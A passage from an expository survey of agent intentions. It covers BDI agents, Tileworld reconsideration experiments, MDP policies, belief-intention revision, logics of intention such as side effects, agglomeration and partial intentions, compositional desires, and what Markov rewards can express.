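| B | 70 | 2 | 1 | 17.5 |

If v is 15, hole A makes the robot reconsider, and it wastes time confirming that its current plan is better. Hole B doesn't make it reconsider, so the robot passes up a hole with over four times the estimated value of its target.

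David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran the best-known experiments on bold and cautious agents in 1991, using a simpler Tileworld. There were no tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole, and it always knew where the holes were. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, their bold agent reconsidered only after completing its current plan, and a third agent reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly and the cautious agent did best when it changed very fast. Simari and Parsons write in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* that performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

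Suppose a hole is six steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 8 units. The cautious agent plans before every step, so it needs 18. If holes last for hundreds of units, the bold agent scores more than twice as fast. But if the hole disappears after the bold agent's second step, it walks four more steps to an empty square, while a cautious agent would change course the next time it planned. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would lose nothing by reconsidering.

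Cariani objects that a timetable for reconsidering ignores what has changed. Martijn Schut and colleagues tried to fix this by having the agent divide its average distance from all squares by the number of new holes, and deliberate again if the result is less than its distance from the target. Suppose the target is 6 steps away and the average distance is 8. With one new hole, the result is 8, so the agent keeps going. With two, it is 4, so the agent deliberates again. Cariani replies that the formula ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how near they are, and that it is just a check on the environment, although Schut and colleagues present it as reasoning about whether to reason.

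Comparing the overall desirability of the options would be more accurate, but would take nearly as much work as deliberating. Cariani instead proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to judge. In the table, hole B would then trigger reconsideration because it is close. Hole A would still trigger it because of its points, so the proposal reduces missed opportunities better than it reduces false alarms.

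### Whether an ideal agent would need intentions

If agents need intentions because their time is limited, an agent with unlimited computing power might not need them, since it could recompute the best act at every moment. Simari and Parsons extend the correspondence between BDI plans and MDP policies from single plans to whole agents, which offers a way to test this. For each state, one can work out which intention a BDI agent would adopt if it deliberated there, and which action its plan would start with. Together these actions form a policy, which is optimal if the agent deliberates and plans well enough. Simari and Parsons therefore conclude that the BDI model is not inherently suboptimal. They extend their result to POMDPs by replacing states with belief states.

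However, the construction describes the most cautious kind of agent, one that deliberates in every state. A committed agent's actions also depend on its earlier decisions. Two robots on the same square, with the same holes around them, may be heading for different holes. A policy can represent such a robot only if the state includes the robot's current intention. Yet a standard MDP with discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Remembering an earlier decision therefore can't raise the expected reward, so an ideal agent in such an MDP doesn't need intentions.

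The conclusion is less secure when other people are involved. The traveller described earlier thinks that the 7 a.m. and 9 a.m. trains are equally good. If she is an ideal maximiser who leaves the choice until the morning, she can tell her friend only that she might be on either train. If the friend needs to know when to meet her, she should choose a train now and stick to it. A fixed rule for breaking ties would also work, but it would then serve the same function as an intention.

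Most real agents are far from ideal. In the simplified Tileworld, a state consists of the positions of the agent and the holes, so an n × n grid has n² · 2^(n²) states.

| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 20 × 20 | about 10¹²³ |

Simari and Parsons put the limit for an exact solution at a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid. For larger grids they used approximate policies. Some were based on only the nearest one, two or three holes, and another combined solutions for four 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window around the agent. They compared the policies with a BDI agent at different rates of change, with 20 runs at each rate. The approximate policies did better on a 7 × 7 grid, and the BDI agent did better on a 20 × 20 grid.

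This is evidence for the BDI agent as a whole, but not for commitment in particular, because the BDI agent could plan a route to any hole on the grid while the approximate policies ignored most of them. A fairer test of commitment would compare agents that differ only in how long they keep their intentions, as Kinny and Georgeff did.

Intentions can also give an MDP solver a starting point. In their paper on the correspondence, Simari and Parsons assign rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, to the states along a planned route, and use a standard algorithm to spread values to the neighbouring states. The agent can start moving before the algorithm finishes. If it leaves the route early on, it takes the shortest way back, and with more computation it finds better ways to continue. But the values come from the plan, and the agent's utilities affect them only through a single number for the plan's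 worth, so more computation makes the agent better at completing the plan even if it should have chosen another one.

### Revising beliefs and intentions together

When an agent gives up an intention, or learns something that undermines one, it has to make its remaining beliefs and plans consistent again. Most formal work on this assumed that the outcomes of actions are certain. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) presented the first framework for uncertain outcomes.

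In one example, Theo has $5 and intends to go to a concert tomorrow. A ticket costs $5. He believes that if he goes to the ticket office today, he will get into the concert with probability at least 0.9. If he stays at home, there is a chance of at most 0.01 that the venue will post him a free ticket. He also wants to buy a $5 beer tomorrow. He could do both if a free ticket arrived, so a test that requires only that both be possible would let him intend both.

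Motamed and colleagues replace that test with a threshold θ, which the designer chooses. An intention is θ-coherent with an agent's beliefs if some MDP compatible with those beliefs has a policy that achieves the intention with probability greater than θ. If θ is 0.05, the concert and the beer each pass on their own, but together they fail because no policy achieves both with a probability above 0.01.

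The threshold also affects what Theo believes about his future. Motamed and colleagues distinguish strong beliefs, which are about the environment and don't depend on what the agent does, from weak beliefs, which assume that the agent will carry out its intentions. If Theo intends to go to the concert, he weakly believes that he will have no money afterwards. With θ set to 0, he wouldn't believe this, because he might get a free ticket. The distinction also addresses the Little Nell problem. Her rescuer weakly believes that she will be safe, but this belief depends on his intention to save her, so it gives him no reason to drop that intention.

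An agent revises its strong beliefs first and then adjusts its intentions to fit. Suppose a friend tells Theo that the band has become famous, so that the chance of getting a ticket at the office is now at most 0.01. This contradicts his old belief, so he can't simply add it. In the computable version of the framework, the designer supplies a list of weaker and weaker versions of each belief. The agent goes down the list to the first version that is consistent with the news and adds the news to that. Theo might keep his beliefs about his money and the free tickets and give up only the one about the ticket office. The agent then revises its intentions in the same way, with θ-coherence as the test. No option now gives Theo more than a 0.01 chance of getting in, so he gives up the concert.

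Motamed and colleagues conclude that Theo must give up his intention after hearing the news, but this is true only if he still believes that free tickets are unlikely. Their postulates would also permit an agent to abandon all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. If Theo did this, he would have no view about free tickets, so some MDP compatible with his beliefs would make one likely and he could keep his intention. For the same reason, an agent's intentions count as coherent more easily when it has fewer beliefs.

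The framework also has no utilities. If Theo considers a new intention to buy a beer, the postulates require him to accept it and drop the concert, no matter how much more he would enjoy the concert. Motamed and colleagues plan a version in which an agent can refuse a new intention that isn't coherent with its beliefs, but that wouldn't help here, because buying the beer is coherent with Theo's beliefs when considered on its own. He would need to compare the beer with the concert before revising his intentions, and the framework doesn't cover deliberation.

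A fixed threshold can also be too strict when an agent has many intentions. Suppose θ is 0.5 and an agent has several independent errands, each of which it will complete with probability 0.9. It can intend six of them, since the chance of completing all six is 0.53. Adding a seventh lowers the chance to 0.48, so the agent has to drop one. A person would more sensibly keep all seven errands on the list and expect to miss one.

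### BDI agents with learned parts

The designer of a classical BDI agent has to write its plans and the rules for revising its beliefs, but machine learning can supply some of these parts. According to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, researchers propose dozens of such systems every year. The survey divides the BDI cycle into components that interpret sensor data, revise beliefs, generate options, filter them into intentions and choose actions, and identifies which components each system replaces with a learned model. It also discusses a proposal by Alessandro Ricci and colleagues for "generative BDI" agents, in which generative AI handles key steps of the cycle while the beliefs, goals and intentions remain explicit.

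A language model could turn a repair request in ordinary English into a goal for Rosie, or write a new plan when nothing in her library applies. A learned model could also estimate how often each plan succeeds, which would supply the probabilities that AgentSpeak lacks. The interpreter would still keep the stack and execute one step at a time, so an engineer could see what Rosie was trying to do. But no engineer would have checked a plan written during the repair. It might have the wrong context or leave out a step, so the system would need some way to test it before adding it to the stack.

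Many builders of agents based on language models leave out the BDI structure. These agents often keep a written record of their situation, which the model reads to produce the next action. Ricci and colleagues call this trend "eliminativism" because it treats beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary. The survey calls it dangerous, arguing that engineers need these high-level concepts to design agents properly. This argument is about software engineering and doesn't show that agents with explicit intentions perform better.

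The survey's count of systems is a poor guide to how many of them keep intentions, because it includes any system whose parts correspond even partly to the BDI model. For example, a text record can count as a set of beliefs even if the system's description never mentions belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder's program for the tiger problem has explicit beliefs but stores no intention from one move to the next. The problem hardly requires one, since the best policy depends only on the belief state.

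## Which further intentions follow from the ones an agent has

A patient who intends to have a tooth filled should also intend to go to the dentist, since he can't have the filling otherwise. He may be just as sure that the filling will hurt, but he doesn't intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque used this example to illustrate the side-effect problem, which is how a theory of intention can require him to intend the visit without requiring him to intend the pain. Another problem is whether an agent who intends each of ten things this month, but doubts that all ten will work out, must also intend to do all ten.

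### Consistency, agglomeration and closure

Logicians write Iφ for "the agent intends that φ". Four principles dominate the discussion:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Consistency | If the agent intends φ, it doesn't intend not-φ |
| Agglomeration | If it intends φ and intends ψ, it intends φ and ψ together |
| Closure under entailment | If φ entails ψ and it intends φ, it intends ψ |
| Closure under equivalence | If φ and ψ entail each other, it intends both or neither |

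Agglomeration extends the demand for consistency to plans as a whole. Suppose a woman intends to run each of three errands and knows she has time for only two. No two of the errands conflict, but agglomeration requires her to intend to run all three, which she knows she can't do.

Closure is harder to assess, because people should intend some consequences of what they intend but need not intend others. Beddor and Goldstein (2023), in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, describe Ana, who intends to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix this winter. It would make no sense to add that she doesn't intend to ski at Chamonix. Yet King William III could intend to avoid war with France without intending to avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons. And the police may intend to arrest whoever committed a murder without intending that there was a murder, which they know they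 can't control.

Another character, Carol, intends to get drunk. She believes that she has to buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. She should intend to buy the alcohol, but she needn't intend the hangover. The doctrine of double effect treats this difference as morally important. It distinguishes a bomber who destroys a munitions factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, from one who drops the same bomb in order to kill them.

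### Why possible worlds force closure

In the possible-worlds models described earlier, an agent intends whatever is true in all its intention worlds. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true wherever φ is, so an agent that intends φ also intends ψ. If φ and ψ are equivalent, they are true in exactly the same worlds, so the models can't represent an agent that intends one without the other. The definition also guarantees agglomeration, and it guarantees consistency if there is at least one intention world.

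Logic alone doesn't entail that fillings hurt, so whether the patient intends the pain depends on how his intention worlds relate to his beliefs. A theorist could require all his intention worlds to be among his belief worlds, a condition similar to strong realism. The patient then intends to visit the dentist, because he does so in every belief world in which he has the filling. But he is also in pain in all of those worlds, so he intends the pain too. He even intends everything he believes, including that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476. If the theorist requires only that some intention world be a belief world, it no longer follows that he intends either the pain or the visit.

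Cohen and Levesque used persistence to avoid this. If the patient learns that the dentist may have an anaesthetic, he stops preferring futures in which he is in pain, even though he doesn't yet believe that he will escape it. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal, and by their definition he didn't intend it. But whether he intends the pain then depends on what he happens to learn. Under the simplified definition given earlier, a patient who never hears of anaesthetics keeps the goal of pain until he feels it, so he does intend it.

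Designers of artificial agents may accept closure, the principle that an agent intends everything its intentions entail. Singh's chapter *Intentions* gives the example of an operation that entails a day in hospital. A person can intend the operation without intending the day in hospital. But an engineer looking at an agent from outside considers only its possible actions and their results, and no action produces the operation without the hospital stay. The engineer may also want to hold the agent responsible for everything its choices entail, and logics that block closure can be hard to compute with. Singh still regards closure as a shortcoming for anyone who wants to clarify what intentions are.

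### Intentions as answers to a question

Beddor and Goldstein keep the intention worlds, and they require them to be belief worlds, but they add a second condition. They treat an intention as an answer to the question "What to do?", and they model that question as a partition. A partition divides the relevant worlds into cells that don't overlap and that together include every world. Each cell is a course of action that the agent is considering, and the whole partition is the agent's decision problem. Carol's has four cells:

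| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Buys alcohol | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
| Doesn't buy alcohol | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |

A proposition is defined on a decision problem if it is true throughout some of the cells and false throughout the rest. "Carol drinks" is defined because it is true in cells 1 and 3 and nowhere else. "Carol has a hangover" is undefined if, for example, the relevant worlds include some in which she drinks but feels fine the next day. An agent intends φ if and only if φ is true in all the agent's intention worlds and defined on the agent's decision problem. Carol buys alcohol, drinks and has a hangover in all her intention worlds, but she intends only to buy alcohol and to drink.

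The theory needs a principle that includes buying alcohol in the partition but excludes the hangover. Beddor and Goldstein require the decision problem to cover any act that the agent believes is a necessary means to an act it is considering. They argue that an agent with limited attention should use it where it helps. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to get her drink, while thinking about the hangover doesn't. They also exclude whatever the agent believes is outside its control, which explains why the police don't intend the murder.

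But if Carol thinks hard about the hangover and decides to drink anyway, she still doesn't intend the hangover. Beddor and Goldstein suggest building the partition only from acts that she believes will help cause what she wants on balance. They offer this as one option among several, so their semantics relies on a separate account of how means differ from side effects.

The theory as described so far also has too little closure. Suppose Ana's decision problem has only two cells, one where she skis at both resorts and one where she doesn't ski at both. "Ana skis at Chamonix" is undefined on this decision problem, so she could intend to ski at both resorts without intending to ski at Chamonix. Beddor and Goldstein correct this by giving each sentence a subject matter, which is also a partition. The subject matter of a simple sentence has two cells, one where the sentence is true and one where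 it is false. The subject matter of "Ana skis at Zermatt and at Chamonix" has four: both resorts, only Zermatt, only Chamonix, and neither. An agent can intend a sentence only if its decision problem is at least as fine as the sentence's subject matter.

Anyone who intends to take both trips must now have a decision problem that distinguishes all four cases (both trips, only the first, only the second, and neither), so she also intends each trip. Agglomeration, the principle that someone who intends each trip intends both, follows too, because a decision problem that covers each trip covers the combination.

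Closure still has some exceptions. Ana may intend to buy a dog without intending to buy a mammal, though this sounds odd. Beddor and Goldstein ask us to imagine that she buys a beagle and learns that evening that biologists have reclassified dogs as a kind of furry bird. She doesn't mind, and it isn't obvious that any of her intentions has failed.

### Khaitovich and Özgün's objection

Partitions consist of sets of worlds, so they can't distinguish two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds. This can be a problem even in Carol's case. Suppose the relevant worlds are those compatible with her beliefs, and she is certain that she will have a hangover if and only if she drinks. "Carol has a hangover" is then true in cells 1 and 3, just like "Carol drinks", so the theory implies that she intends to have a hangover as well as to drink.

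*Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) argues that a logic of intention should give up closure under equivalence as well as closure under entailment. Such a logic is hyperintensional, meaning it can treat two sentences differently even if they are true in exactly the same worlds.

In Khaitovich and Özgün's first example, a dental patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment reduces the chance to 50%. They say that by agreeing to treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance, because he controls the reduction in risk but not the risk that remains. This example isn't fully convincing, because he is trying to bring the chance of losing his teeth down from certainty to 50%. Saying that he intends to lose them with a 50% chance may sound wrong only because it leaves out the comparison with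 no treatment.

In a better case, a monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. A citizen knows that she pays her taxes if and only if they go to ceremonies. She intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble, and has no intention about the ceremonies.

In the third example, a station has two platforms, and one train leaves each platform every hour. Each train has a code, so (2;13) is the 13:00 from platform 2. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), and the clerk looks for it in a pile of 48. The clerk knows what the code means but is thinking only about codes. He intends to sell the ticket for (2;13) without intending to sell a ticket for a train that leaves at 13:00.

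Beddor and Goldstein's theory implies that the agent intends both that the train leaves at 13:00 and that it leaves from platform 2. His partition has a cell for each ticket. The first proposition is true in two of those cells and the second is true in 24, so both are defined. Both are also true in all his intention worlds.

### A logic with unstructured decision problems

Khaitovich and Özgün treat decision problems as basic objects with no internal structure, instead of building them out of worlds. A function s specifies which problems each simple sentence would at least partly settle. Two problems a and b can combine into a larger one, a ⊕ b. A sentence that partly settles a problem also partly settles any larger problem that contains it.

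The function s extends to complex sentences. Not-φ settles the same problems as φ, because each determines whether φ is true. "φ or ψ" settles the problems that φ and ψ both settle. "φ and ψ" settles a problem if that problem combines one that φ settles with one that ψ settles. These rules imply that a complex sentence settles a problem exactly when every simple sentence in it does.

For each world w, the model specifies the set R(w) of the agent's intention worlds and the decision problem f(w) that the agent is working on. With [φ] for the set of worlds where φ is true, the truth condition is:

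Iφ is true at w if and only if R(w) ⊆ [φ] and f(w) ∈ s(φ)

The logic's five axioms for intention use a tautology, written T(φ) here, that joins "p or not p" for every simple sentence p in φ. Because T(φ) is true in every world, the agent intends it exactly when φ would partly settle the agent's problem. The symbol □ means "in every world", and ⊤ is a tautology that contains no simple sentences.

| Axiom | Meaning |
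|---|---|
| I⊤ | The agent always has at least this trivial intention |
| Iφ → I T(φ) | It intends only what would partly settle its problem |
| Iφ → ¬I¬φ | Its intentions are consistent |
| (Iφ ∧ Iψ) ↔ I(φ ∧ ψ) | It intends a conjunction exactly when it intends both parts |
| □(ψ → φ) → ((Iψ ∧ I T(φ)) → Iφ) | It intends a necessary consequence of what it intends if that consequence would partly settle its problem |

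Khaitovich and Özgün prove that these axioms, together with ordinary propositional logic and the standard rules for □, yield exactly the inferences that are valid in their models.

A model with a single world is enough to refute closure under equivalence. In the clerk's case, let p be "the customer gets the ticket for train (2;13)" and q be "the customer gets a ticket for the 13:00 from platform 2". Problem a is which ticket to take from the pile, problem b is when and where the customer will depart, and c = a ⊕ b. Sentence p settles a and c, and q settles b and c. Both sentences are true in the only world, w, so they are equivalent. The clerk is working on a, and w is his only intention world. He intends p, because it is true in all his intention worlds and settles a, but he doesn't intend q, because it doesn't settle a. If he were working on c, he would intend both.

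The logic allows the right answer here but doesn't explain why p settles a and q doesn't, because the modeler decides that. If the ticket were in a locked drawer, the clerk ought to intend to unlock the drawer, but the axioms imply that he does only if the modeler includes unlocking it in his problem. The axioms contain no equivalent of Beddor and Goldstein's rule about necessary means. Khaitovich and Özgün leave belief and a formal account of control for later work. The language also lacks probabilities, so it can distinguish the dental patient's two descriptions only by treating them as unrelated simple sentences.

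### Many intentions, each likely to succeed

Khaitovich and Özgün adopt agglomeration but acknowledge that it is contentious. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive it from a requirement on belief. If intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, and beliefs agglomerate, then an agent's intentions must be jointly believable. According to the notes, beliefs may not always agglomerate, because of the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they all will.

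The same problem arises for intentions. Suppose an agent believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.9 and may intend only what she believes she will achieve. She has ten intentions, each with a 0.95 chance of success, and their outcomes are independent.

| Intentions combined | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.60 |

She may intend each of the ten plans, and any two together, but not any three. The probabilities depend on how the plans' risks are related. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 if the only thing that could ruin any of them is a single event that would ruin them all, but 0.50 if no two can fail together.

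The easiest solution is to drop the requirement that she believe she will succeed. Bratman's consistency demand is weaker, and a plan with a 60% chance of complete success satisfies it. She can then intend all ten things together while accepting that something may well go wrong. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Richard Holton also rejects the belief requirement, arguing that an intention requires at most a partial belief in success.

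### Intentions that can't all succeed

*A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) describes cases in which the agent knows that complete success is impossible. The title refers to the preface paradox, in which a historian believes every claim in her book but concedes in the preface that at least one must be false. In one of Goldstein's cases, Susan wants to see 20 European cathedrals and plans a time and route for each, but she can afford only 19 tickets. This doesn't worry her, because she is confident that a strike or a special event will keep her out of at least one. So she intends to visit each cathedral but also intends to skip at least one. Agglomeration would require her to intend to visit all 20, which contradicts her intention to skip one.

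In his other case, Sam makes 100 well-researched New Year's resolutions. An omniscient demon tells her that one of them would be so harmful that she would do better not to carry out all 100, and offers to prevent that one without saying which it is. She accepts. She intends each of the 100 acts, and also intends that one of them not happen.

Goldstein concludes that agglomeration is false and that intentions come in degrees, which should obey the laws of probability. An agent fully intends an act if her degree of intention is above a threshold. Suppose a full intention has value R if it fits the agent's goal and −W if it conflicts with it. If her degree of intention is x, the expected value of having the full intention is xR − (1 − x)W. This is positive when x is greater than W / (W + R), so if W is nine times R, the threshold is 0.9. If Susan intends to degree 1 to skip at least one of 20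 cathedrals, her degrees of intention to visit them can average at most 0.95. Each can still be above 0.9, so she can fully intend to visit each cathedral without fully intending to visit them all.

The theory gives a different result for Bratman's video-game case, in which a player shoots at two targets and knows that he can't hit both. His two degrees of intention can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both exceed a threshold of one half or more. He therefore doesn't fully intend to hit each target, which agrees with Bratman's view that he only tries to. Goldstein accepts that answer for two targets but finds it much less plausible that Susan, with her detailed plans for 20 cathedrals, doesn't intend to visit any of them.

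In Goldstein's account, a degree of intention is the strength of a mixture of dispositions to perform the act, to look for means to it and not to reconsider it. He admits that this account fits difficult acts badly, since an agent may be fully committed to something she would rarely manage to do. The laws of probability also bring back the side-effect problem. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ, so an agent who intends φ strongly enough must intend ψ as well. Beddor and Goldstein point out that a threshold theory could avoid this result by adding their condition that ψ be defined on the agent's decision problem.

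### Partial intentions and backup plans

Holton proposed a different kind of partial intention. Archer discusses Holton's main example in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* (2017). A man has to return or renew his library books today. He could drop them off after a seminar, but he often gets absorbed in ideas and cycles straight home. He could renew them online instead, but the password is at home and he would need to take his laptop. He packs both the books and the laptop. If he returns the books he can't renew them, so he can't consistently intend to do both, yet his behaviour is sensible.

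Holton calls an intention partial if the agent has one or more alternative intentions aimed at the same end. Partial intentions don't have to be compatible with each other, but the man still has to prepare for both, which explains why he packs both the books and the laptop. The definition doesn't apply to Susan, because her visits aren't alternative ways of achieving a single end.

Archer thinks ordinary intentions are enough to explain the packing. A single intention to return or renew the books wouldn't explain it, because the man could satisfy that intention without the laptop. But he can consistently intend both to try to return them and to try to renew them. Holton objects that if he gets home with the books still in his bag, he didn't even try to return them. Archer answers that someone can intend to try and then forget. On his account, trying to do something involves doing everything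 in one's power that one believes is necessary for it. For example, Emma has $500 and bids for a vase. When the price passes $350, she stops bidding and so stops trying to buy it. By the same standard, the man who intends to try both methods must pack for both.

Archer dismisses a simpler description, on which the man intends to return the books and also intends to renew them if he fails. He argues that "if he doesn't return them, he renews them" is logically equivalent to "he returns them or renews them", which the man can make true without the laptop. But this treats a conditional intention as an intention to make an if-then sentence true. A plan for what to do if the first plan fails gives the man a reason to bring the laptop even if he expects not to need it. Archer's argument also assumes closure under equivalence, but Khaitovich and Özgün's logic wouldn't block the inference, because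 the two sentences contain the same simple sentences.

Conditional intentions also offer a defence of agglomeration in Susan's case. She may intend to visit each cathedral if it is open and she still has money for a ticket. She could carry out all 20 intentions together, even though she will see at most 19 cathedrals. Goldstein would probably reply that her plans for each visit are as definite as anyone's, and that if they contain a hidden condition, so do most ordinary intentions. Most ordinary intentions may indeed contain one, since people who intend to visit a museum don't usually intend to break in if it is closed.

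Another objection, which Khaitovich and Özgün attribute to Steven Sverdlik, is that agglomeration leads agents towards a single enormous intention. Beddor and Goldstein accept something close to this. They give each agent one decision problem that covers all its options, because what someone cooks for dinner may affect what he can have for lunch. With just 16 possible dinners and 16 possible lunches, that decision problem has 256 cells. A real agent could not keep considering every combination for long, and Bratman argues that agents have intentions partly to avoid such work. In *On the principle of intention agglomeration*, Zhu (2010) defends a refined version of the principle based on the needs of agents with limited resources. One way to limit the work would be to require agents to combine only intentions that compete for the same time or money. Susan would then have to consider her cathedral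 visits together, because they all draw on one budget, but she could leave out her plans for next year.

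## How complex goals are built from simple ones

Agglomeration requires an agent to combine its intentions but doesn't explain how. Someone who can want tea and then a scone can also want a scone and then tea, or just one of the two, without learning anything more about either. This suggests that goals are compositional, which means that the meaning of a complex goal depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the agent combines them. Whether goals are compositional depends on what counts as a goal's meaning, which might be the actions the goal leads to or the outcomes that would satisfy it.

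### Desires as programs

*Compositional desires as compositional programs* (Velez-Ginorio, 2021) defines a small programming language called Act, in which each program is a desire. The simplest program names one object. (Or A B) is the desire for either A or B, and (Then A B) is the desire for A first and B afterwards. Programs can contain other programs, so (Then A (Or B C)) is the desire for A followed by either B or C.

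The first step in running a program is to turn the desire into a list of alternatives, each an ordered sequence of objects. A single object A becomes [A]. "Or" puts the alternatives from both of its parts into one list. "Then" follows each alternative from its first part with each alternative from its second, so (Then A (Or B C)) becomes two alternatives, [A, B] and [A, C]. Velez-Ginorio calls these lists intentions. They are closer to options than to intentions in Bratman's sense, because the agent has not yet settled on one of them.

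Act needs no separate rule for "and", because (And A B), the desire for A and B in any order, can be defined as (Or (Then A B) (Then B A)). A man who wants either plain tea or coffee with milk, and then a scone, has three alternatives: [tea, scone], [coffee, milk, scone] and [milk, coffee, scone]. For three objects, (And A (And B C)) gives only four of the six possible orders, because B and C always stay next to each other. To allow all six, the programmer has to list them.

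In the last step, Act turns alternatives into movements by placing the objects on a grid and using an MDP to find good routes to them. The utility of an alternative is its reward minus its cost, divided by τ. The agent picks each alternative with a probability proportional to e raised to its utility. If two alternatives have the same reward but costs of 4 and 6, the agent picks the one with cost 4 with probability 0.88 when τ is 1, and 0.73 when τ is 2.

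### Why intentions compose and actions don't

Velez-Ginorio uses a square room to show which of these levels is compositional. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, with A in the top left and B in the top right.

| Desire | Intention | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | [A] | up, up |
| B | [B] | diagonally up and right, twice |
| (Then A B) | [A, B] | up, up, right, right |

Joining [A] to [B] gives [A, B], which is the correct intention. Joining the two lists of actions gives two steps up and two diagonal steps, which would take the agent to A and then into the wall. Desires in Act are therefore compositional if their meanings are intentions, but not if their meanings are sequences of actions.

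The actions for B fail here because they were chosen for an agent starting in the bottom left corner. A policy for reaching B would also specify what to do from the top left corner, so the agent could follow its policy for A and then its policy for B. This works when the agent must reach two given places in order, but it can fail when there are several ways to achieve the first goal. Suppose a traveller wants coffee and then a train. Café A is two minutes from her hotel and café B is three, but the station is five minutes from A and only one from B. Her best policy for coffee alone would take her to A, but since she also wants the train, she should go to B, for a total of four minutes instead of seven. Act avoids this mistake because it keeps [A, station] and [B, station] as separate alternatives until it has worked out how long each takes.

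Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue more generally that combining rational behaviours directly does not preserve rationality. A rat may have the goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, or the goal of reaching the same big cheese and a small pink one. Its best route bends to one side for the first goal and to the other side for the second. If the rat averages the two routes, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. If it combines the goals first and then plans, it collects all three.

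Averaging is a crude way to combine two routes, so the example doesn't rule out other methods. But the café case gives a reason to expect that they may fail too, because the best behaviour for a simple goal includes no information about the rejected alternatives, and the combined goal may need one of them.

### Tests of Act on human judgements

Velez-Ginorio tested whether people infer desires from behaviour as Act predicts. The model applies Bayes' rule, with lower prior probabilities for more complex programs. Suppose an agent visits A and then C. An agent with the desire (Then A C) must visit them in that order. An agent with the desire (And A C) would do so only half the time if both orders took equal effort, so the observation is twice as likely under the first desire. If going to A first makes the route longer, the evidence for (Then A C) is even stronger.

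Participants saw an agent's path on a small map with three locations and rated three candidate desires from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, the paths were complete. In the second, they stopped short of the final location, and in half of the maps a wall blocked some routes. In the third, participants judged which procedure a worker was following to maintain a factory.

| Experiment | Participants | Stimuli | Correlation with Act | Correlation with the alternative model |
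|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paths | 33 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Partial paths | 30 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Factory procedures | 30 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The alternative model in the first experiment checked only whether the path satisfied a desire, regardless of its cost. The other two experiments used a version that could handle unfinished paths, but cost still had almost no effect on its ratings. In one trial, the agent reached B and then set off towards C. Participants and Act both gave "B then A" a low rating, because heading towards C would have been a poor way to get to A. The alternative model rated that desire much higher.

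These results are good evidence that people take costs into account when they interpret behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about compositionality, because the alternative models had the same grammar and the same prior as Act. Testing the grammar would require a model that builds complex desires differently, or doesn't build them at all. Velez-Ginorio notes that the experiments could have varied the syntax too, and doubts that behaviour alone can reveal the mechanism that produces it.

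### What a reward function can express

Act computes the rewards in its MDP from the desire. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the designer usually starts with the rewards. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel and Ho treat rewards as part of a goal's syntax, meaning the form in which an agent or designer represents it. The goal's semantics is the set of preferences over behaviour that this form expresses.

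Different reward functions can favour the same behaviour, but a small change to the rewards can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours gives herself 5 points whenever she cuts five minutes off her time. She can collect points forever by slowing down and speeding up again. If she also loses 5 points for every five minutes she slips back, each such cycle earns her nothing, and the points no longer give her a reason to depart from her original goal. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they are differences between the values of a single function of the state, as they are here.

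A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the agent's latest experience, such as its current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such rewards can't express every task. One kind of task they consider is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a task if it makes all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse. For example, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid if any direction will do.

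We can see why in a smaller case, where a shopper buys trousers in one shop and a jacket in the next, and wants one to be black and the other blue. The state records only which shop he is in. Let the rewards be t₁ for black trousers, t₂ for blue trousers, j₁ for a black jacket and j₂ for a blue one.

| | Black jacket | Blue jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Black trousers | t₁ + j₁ | t₁ + j₂ |
| Blue trousers | t₂ + j₁ | t₂ + j₂ |

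The two acceptable outfits have a combined value of t₁ + t₂ + j₁ + j₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, the acceptable outfits cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.

Some tasks can be expressed only under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as they are all worth more than the unacceptable ones. If the shopper objects only to wearing all blue, a reward of −1 for each blue item gives the acceptable outfits values of 0, −1 and −1, and the all-blue outfit a value of −2. The three acceptable outfits can't have equal values unless the all-blue outfit has that value too.

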